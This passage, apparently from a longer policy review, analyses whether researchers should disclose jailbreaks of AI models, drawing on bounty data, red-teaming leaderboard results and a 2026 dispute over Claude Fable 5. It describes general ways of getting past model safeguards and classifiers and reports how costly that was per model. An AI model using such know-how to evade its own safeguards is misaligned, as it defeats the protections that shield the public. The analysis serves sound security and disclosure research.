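Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this happens more often than in software. They support this with examples rather than measurements. Their conclusion is about models and methods, and jailbreaks are a different case. If someone reports an input that gets past the safeguards of a chatbot on a company's own servers, the company can change the system for everyone at once. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, that favors disclosure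 if a fix exists.

### Red-teaming as "security theater"

Like Rescorla, other critics doubt the value of looking for flaws at all. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it or what counted as success. They argue that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

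They found that testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of failure because it was easy to produce, and may have left harder ones untested. This is worse than wasted effort because a company can report thousands of successful attacks and still have learned little about the flaws a patient attacker would find.

Feffer and colleagues also found no standard for reporting results. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of harmful behavior, and only one led to the release of a full dataset, Anthropic's collection of 38,961 attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes that collection, says most organizations have strong incentives not to share their findings because the results may embarrass them. It also says researchers had no common rules for releasing such material.

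*Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes the same complaint, arguing that red-teaming lets companies show that they are acting on public fears, although it can't find every problem that safety training leaves behind. At the hacker conference DEF CON, nearly 500 people tested AI models, and even newcomers found flaws. But Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, said that public red-teaming wasn't possible, because nobody had properly documented what the models were supposed to do, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. Without that documentation, a tester can't tell whether a model's behavior is a flaw or intended.

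The public record can't show whether red-teaming works, because companies may do better work in private, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Like Rescorla, they put the burden of proof on the people who favor the activity. But Rescorla worried about the harm that published flaws do, while much of the complaint about red-teaming is that companies publish too little for anyone to judge it.

### The case for open testing

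The case for openness draws on the security field's long experience with secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make flaws harder to find, but they object to relying on secrecy because the flaws remain and the system's owner has a false sense of safety.

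They give the example of anonymized data. In the 2000s, companies and public bodies released census records, film ratings and search histories with the names removed, and researchers showed that they could still identify people in them. Experts had voiced doubts for years, but practice changed only after someone demonstrated an attack. This is a good example of publication changing behavior, but nobody could withdraw the data already released, so the people in it did not benefit.

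Hall and colleagues also see limits to the comparison with AI. A company that publishes the measures it uses to train or filter a model may make them easier to game. And it can be unclear whom to tell about a flaw. If a model repeats private text from its training data, a researcher might owe a warning to the model's maker, the owner of the data or the people the text describes. These parties' interests may conflict.

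A second argument is that outsiders find flaws that a model's makers miss. Longpre and colleagues list many examples from released models, including researchers who got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into languages with little training data, and others who removed safeguards through the companies' own services for customizing models. These cases show that outside testing finds real flaws, but they don't show that attackers would have found the same ones, which is the harder part of Rescorla's challenge.

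Most people who do this work seem to mean well. In interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), people who openly share jailbreaks often said they were motivated by curiosity or play, and some hoped to make models safer. Attackers were unlikely to volunteer for the study, so it can't be used to estimate how many people look for jailbreaks in order to use them.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a condition under which repeated testing works. Suppose that in each round t, defenders have at least probability q_t of finding and repairing an attack that is still open. The chance that the attack survives every round so far is then at most the product of the terms (1 − q_t) for those rounds. If the q_t add up to infinity, that product goes to zero and defenders are certain to repair the attack eventually, even if it gets harder to find.

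For example, if q_t is 1/(t + 1), the attack has at most a 1 percent chance of surviving 99 rounds. If q_t is 1/(t + 1)², the bound never falls below one half, so the attack might stay open forever. Internal tests, outside red teams and user reports can all raise q_t, which is a reason to want more of them. But Rescorla's point about delay applies too, because a repair that comes after years of testing doesn't prevent the attacks made before it.

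The third argument, which Rescorla left out of his analysis, is that makers act under outside pressure. The evidence for this in AI is still anecdotal. For example, OpenAI widened its legal protection for researchers after seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. The forum post *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public* supports jailbreaking mainly as a way to put pressure on makers. It proposes that companies name harmless things their models will never do, such as write stories about Victorian England, and let the public try to make the models do them. Testers could keep their methods secret so that the company couldn't patch each one and claim to have solved the problem.

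This reverses ordinary disclosure, since the public learns that a flaw exists but the maker doesn't learn how to fix it. It would avoid giving attackers a method but leave the flaw in place. One commenter also objected that work on pretend problems distracts from real threats.

### Protecting researchers

Security conferences now almost require coordinated disclosure. According to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considers it ethical to publish a flaw 45 to 90 days after telling the maker. USENIX Security expects authors to tell makers as soon as they find a flaw, and may reject their papers if they don't.

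Computer security researchers are also expected to publish the code behind an attack, so that defenders can test their systems. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36 percent of a sample of papers on the security of language software effectively didn't publish their code. It argues that this slows defenders, who must first rebuild the attack. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, not publishing code might also be a sensible precaution, because less skilled attackers need code more than anything else.

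A more basic obstacle for AI researchers was that companies' terms of service banned much of their work. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed a disclosure policy, which usually means keeping details confidential for 90 days. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts, and universities or other independent bodies would help decide who qualifies.

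Under both promises, the company would no longer be the sole judge of good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that the promises wouldn't help attackers, because anyone who broke the disclosure rules would lose the protection. The existing bans deter honest researchers most, which raises the share of finders who are black hats and so strengthens the case for disclosing what honest researchers do find. But the evidence that the bans deter research came from informal talks among the 23 authors and their colleagues, and the authors say the trade-offs need more empirical study.

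### Where people can report a jailbreak

Most AI companies still have no clear channel for reporting flaws in their models. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36 percent had no reporting channel and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. Companies usually accepted reports of conventional security problems, but jailbreaks were in scope only 27 percent of the time.

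The largest developers' rules vary too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) described them as of August 2026 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to several companies, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. The payments in the table come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post written when OpenAI's biology bounty covered GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak is one that works for a wide range of harmful requests.

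| Developer | Route for jailbreak reports | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology bounty | By application, with a nondisclosure agreement; $25,000 for a universal jailbreak; open for about three months |
| Anthropic | Bounty for jailbreaks on biology and similar weapons risks | By application or invitation, with a nondisclosure agreement; up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak program for Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, without a nondisclosure agreement; no payment; publication after agreeing on timing |
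| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | No reward for jailbreaks and no promise of a reply |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Outside the company's bounty program |
| Meta | None | Outside the company's disclosure program |

OpenAI also has a broader safety bounty that covers harm caused by AI agents, but it excludes prompts that merely produce forbidden content. Anyone reporting a flaw must show that it works at least half the time. The forum post objects that a terrorist needs to succeed only once. At the time of the post, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250.

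Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". By Rescorla's reasoning, this has the advantage of letting the maker fix a flaw without revealing it. The better objections are that a researcher may not be free to warn other companies whose models have the same flaw, and that outsiders can't check whether anyone fixed it. The agreements also drive some people away, and many jailbreakers publish on X instead, where attackers can read the method before the maker has responded.

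Companies without a bounty may not respond at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, because acknowledging a report creates a record that a victim could later use against the company.

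People also disagree about how serious a given jailbreak is. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, told *The Atlantic* (as quoted by Willison) that this was just "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense. Anthropic then worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, and opened the more permissive reporting program in the table. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this as a sign that a company's openness depends more on outside pressure than on the size of the risk.

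They want developers to accept reports all year and to publish their grading rules. Nondisclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could warn governments and other affected companies immediately, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This approach is more cautious than full disclosure, and it fits Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider which parts of a finding to release.

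Later, an independent clearinghouse would take in reports, grade them, warn every affected company and publish figures on how quickly each one fixes its flaws. It would follow the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though it works only if developers choose to take part. Sistany warns that a company can improve its ratio of fixed to known flaws by searching less, so the published figures would have to include how hard each company had searched.

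Google says jailbreaks do not belong in a disclosure program. It says fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers to collect feedback inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

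## Where AI models differ from software, and what the evidence shows

A software flaw is usually one mistake at one place in the code, so two people can tell whether they have found the same one. "Jailbreak" is less precise because it can mean an exact prompt or the general technique behind it, and two prompts with no words in common may work for the same reason. The choice of meaning affects both how likely rediscovery is and how much a fix achieves.

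### How often people find the same jailbreak

Nobody seems to have published duplicate rates for jailbreaks like those Herr and colleagues compiled for software. The nearest evidence comes from tests by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

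| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

If the random sample is representative, millions of combinations work on Grok 4.5. Two attackers would almost never find the same one, so the probability of rediscovery (p_r) for an exact prompt is close to zero. But attackers are nearly certain to rediscover some way past the safeguards. An attacker who tried 100 random combinations would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that worked on Grok 4.5, and an 84 percent chance on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

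The expert and random search did best in the same areas, with a correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings of model and area. Timm and colleagues take this to mean that both searches exploited the same weak points. However, the ten pairings cover only two models, and both searches drew on the same 67 techniques, so attackers using other techniques might find different weak points.

So publishing one more prompt that works on a weakly defended model gives attackers little that they couldn't already get for $58, at least if they have tools like FAR.AI's. Fixing that prompt also takes little away from them. Rescorla's inequality still applies, but the amounts on both sides are small. For the two stronger models, there were no universal jailbreaks to compare, so we can't tell from the tests whether separate experts would find the same ones. Companies that run bounties could help answer this by publishing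 how many of their reports are duplicates.

### Whether the next jailbreak gets harder to find

Anthropic has run bounties on successive versions of its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

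| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Second | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Third | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fourth | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rate falls by almost three quarters, but the later counts are very small. If the fourth version had the same rate as the first, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious flaws in it, and they would have a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The hours also don't rise steadily. The four attacks that fully defeated the first version took an average of 27 hours each, the one that defeated the second took 100, and the only serious flaw in the fourth took 30. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

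These versions also differ in design, so the fall in the rate isn't depletion in Rescorla's sense, where each fix leaves one fewer flaw in the same product. But finding flaws did contribute to the fall. Tests of the first version exposed two general weaknesses in checking questions and answers separately, and Anthropic then replaced that design with a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. This supports Waissbein's argument that examples of flaws teach defenders how to deal with a whole class of them.

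Government testers have seen a larger change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert used an already public flaw to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. But these are two selected systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into defenses.

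By June 2026 the best defenses had improved again. In a bounty on Claude Fable 5, about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks and no universal one, according to SC Media. Anthropic's own automated attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards succeeded 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, though the tasks were mostly simple.

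Progress at one company is weak evidence of progress at another. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the expert found about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more.

Working attacks may remain even when these tests find none. Finding nothing in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a success rate as high as about 0.3 percent, which would leave about 300,000 working combinations among 100 million. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against strong defenses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack. It found that both models resisted most attempts but had more weaknesses left than overall averages suggest.

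The evidence is therefore stronger that some companies' models have become harder to attack than that they have fewer flaws. The added difficulty also weakens one of the reasons to disclose. Other people are less likely to find a jailbreak soon if it takes an expert 30 hours than if it takes 10 minutes, so p_r probably falls as defenses improve. The case for disclosure then depends more on whether the company can fix what people report.

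### What a quick fix does to the inequality

Rescorla's exception for fixes that don't reveal the flaw often applies when a company hosts its own model, because attackers have no patch to analyze. They can still notice that a prompt has stopped working.

Let f be the share of public exploitation that a fix made before publication prevents, whoever found the flaw. Publishing after the fix then costs (1 − f)C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there is a probability p_r that a black hat finds the flaw and exploits it privately, after which the company fixes it and the remaining public exploitation follows. With k still the ratio of C_priv to unmitigated C_pub, the expected cost of silence is

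p_r[kC_pub + (1 − f)C_pub].

Disclosure reduces expected harm if

p_r > (1 − f)/((1 − f) + k).

When f is zero, this is Rescorla's original condition. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or k for jailbreaks. As in the earlier example, k is 0.25.

| Illustrative case | f | p_r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fix stops 90 percent of attacks with the exact prompt, but 90 percent of attacks would use variants that it misses | 0.09 | 0.78 |
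| Same fix, but half of attacks would use variants | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Fix stops 90 percent of all attacks, including variants | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Fix stops everything | 1 | 0 |

A broad fix changes the answer a great deal, but a fix for one prompt hardly changes it if attackers can easily write variants, as they often can. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts, and found that the underlying mechanisms still worked. A company that reports blocking a jailbreak "in 99 percent of cases" has given a value for f only if those cases include the variants that attackers would write after publication.

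The formula assumes that someone eventually publishes the flaw. If the finder tells only the company and the details never come out, there is no public phase to offset the benefit, so even a partial fix is worth having. The argument for reporting a jailbreak of a hosted model privately is therefore much stronger than the argument for publishing it. The main risks are that the details leak or that the company does nothing.

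Hosting also affects k, because the company can look for attacks in its own records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its release, the company reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous material past its safeguards. If monitoring cuts private exploitation short and lowers k from 0.25 to 0.05, the required p_r with a 90 percent fix rises from 0.29 to 0.67. Good monitoring therefore makes it safer to stay silent about a flaw, but it can't help with attacks that the company fails to recognize.

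### Copies that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can't change their copies. Attackers can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filters that came with it. For misuse of these copies, f is therefore zero and the required p_r returns to 0.80.

Keeping jailbreaks of open-weight models secret achieves little, even though that figure seems to support it, because someone who can remove the refusals altogether doesn't need a clever prompt. FAR.AI's testers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for their tests. Most of the useful decisions come before release, when a developer can still hold the model back or change its training. The UK institute mentions early evidence that leaving some harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, though it is unclear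 how well this works.

Disclosure is more useful when the victim is someone else who runs the model. A business that builds a customer assistant on an open-weight model can add its own filters, but only if it knows what to guard against. Here f depends on how many such businesses hear about the flaw and act, much like the patching problem that worried Rescorla.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. A jailbreak that unlocks a dangerous skill in a hosted model matters most before an open model has the same skill. Rescorla's point about the value of delay is especially relevant here, because a fix or a period of secrecy may only need to last for months.

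### Attacks that work on several models

Jailbreaks often carry over between companies' models because they exploit tendencies that many models acquire from similar training, whereas a flaw in one company's web browser rarely exists in a rival's. In FAR.AI's tests, some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every area, while others helped only with one model or one area. The same 1,500 combinations produced no universal jailbreaks on the Claude and GPT models, so whether a jailbreak transfers depends on the target's defenses as well as on the attack.

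So f has to cover every model on which the attack works. Suppose two equally popular models share a flaw, and a researcher tells only one of the companies, which then stops 90 percent of attacks on its own model. Across both models f is 0.45, and the required p_r is 0.69 instead of 0.29. Attackers can also switch models, which would lower f further. A quick fix by one company may protect its reputation more than the public.

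Timm and colleagues dealt with this by giving the affected companies the unredacted transcripts and sending their full results to frontier developers before publishing. That approach is practical with a few large developers, but it is harder when the same technique works on dozens of open-weight models whose makers have no address for such reports.

### New kinds of flaw and new examples of old ones

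Rescorla exempted research into new classes of vulnerability, so it matters which jailbreak papers qualify. Software security has separate lists for kinds of weakness and for individual flaws. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend the same division for AI weaknesses that nobody can fully repair. A general attack method would be a class, and each working version a separate vulnerability.

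By that standard, another working prompt that combines known techniques is a new example of an old class. FAR.AI's list of 67 techniques can serve as a rough test, since an attack that someone can assemble from it probably doesn't belong to a new class. But the list is incomplete, so an attack that can't be assembled from it isn't necessarily a new class. People can still learn something from a known attack if it works on a model they believed was safe, but a researcher can usually report that result without printing the prompt.

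The exemption is also weaker for AI. Rescorla valued new classes of flaws because defenders can learn from them, but in AI they may need years to turn the lesson into a defense. Sinha and colleagues give the example of images altered so that a model misidentifies them, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress. Software has such cases too, including Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors, but they are exceptions. A paper on a new class of jailbreak could leave f close to zero on every model at once.

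Publishing a weakness together with a defense can reduce this problem. Anthropic described the two general weaknesses in its first classifier system in the same paper as the design that replaced it. Other companies still had to build that defense themselves.

The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with other companies rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A technique gets the full score for ease of finding if it is public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publication can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity, as it should. A reviewer can also raise the final rating if no fix is likely soon, which corresponds to a low f. But the scale measures only danger, so a researcher can't use it to judge whether defenders would learn enough to make publication worthwhile.

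### Benefits outside the inequality

Even the extended inequality covers only the attacks that disclosure causes or prevents, and leaves out what buyers and regulators learn. A hospital choosing between models, or an official deciding which developers to inspect, would want to know that one model's safeguards could be broken for $58 while another's held. FAR.AI gave them that comparison while withholding the details of successful jailbreaks from the public, so this benefit doesn't require full disclosure.

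It also leaves out research on defenses. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming to compare classifiers that need less computing power. The resulting system needed about a fortieth as much as the second version in the table above and refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. Old attacks can remain useful to researchers after companies have blocked them, though again researchers may not need to publish them.

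### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Disclosure can also cause harm unrelated to attackers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

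Anthropic argued that this was a minor jailbreak because less capable models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the finding added almost nothing to C_pub. But most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. In its first statement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The statement mentioned only minor flaws that were already known, and the exploit appeared in the later account.

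The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed it, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Reports differ on why. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* credits a new filter for the technique in the Amazon report, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* points to Anthropic's security commitments. Anthropic described both the filter and the commitments, which included earlier access for government testers and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

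The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Two weeks earlier, in a post that Willison quoted, Moussouris had argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. So f was very high for this one technique, but the fix made the model less useful to defenders, and it prevented little harm if other models could do the same work.

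Customers, including people who used the model to secure their own software, lost access to it for more than two weeks. In return, the government got its commitments, and Anthropic began setting up a team to watch for urgent reports around the clock. Those changes could help if someone finds a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic considers likely in time. The Amazon report doesn't seem to have been public when the government acted, so sharing it with only a few people would not have prevented the shutdown. A shared severity scale might have prevented it if the government had accepted the rating.
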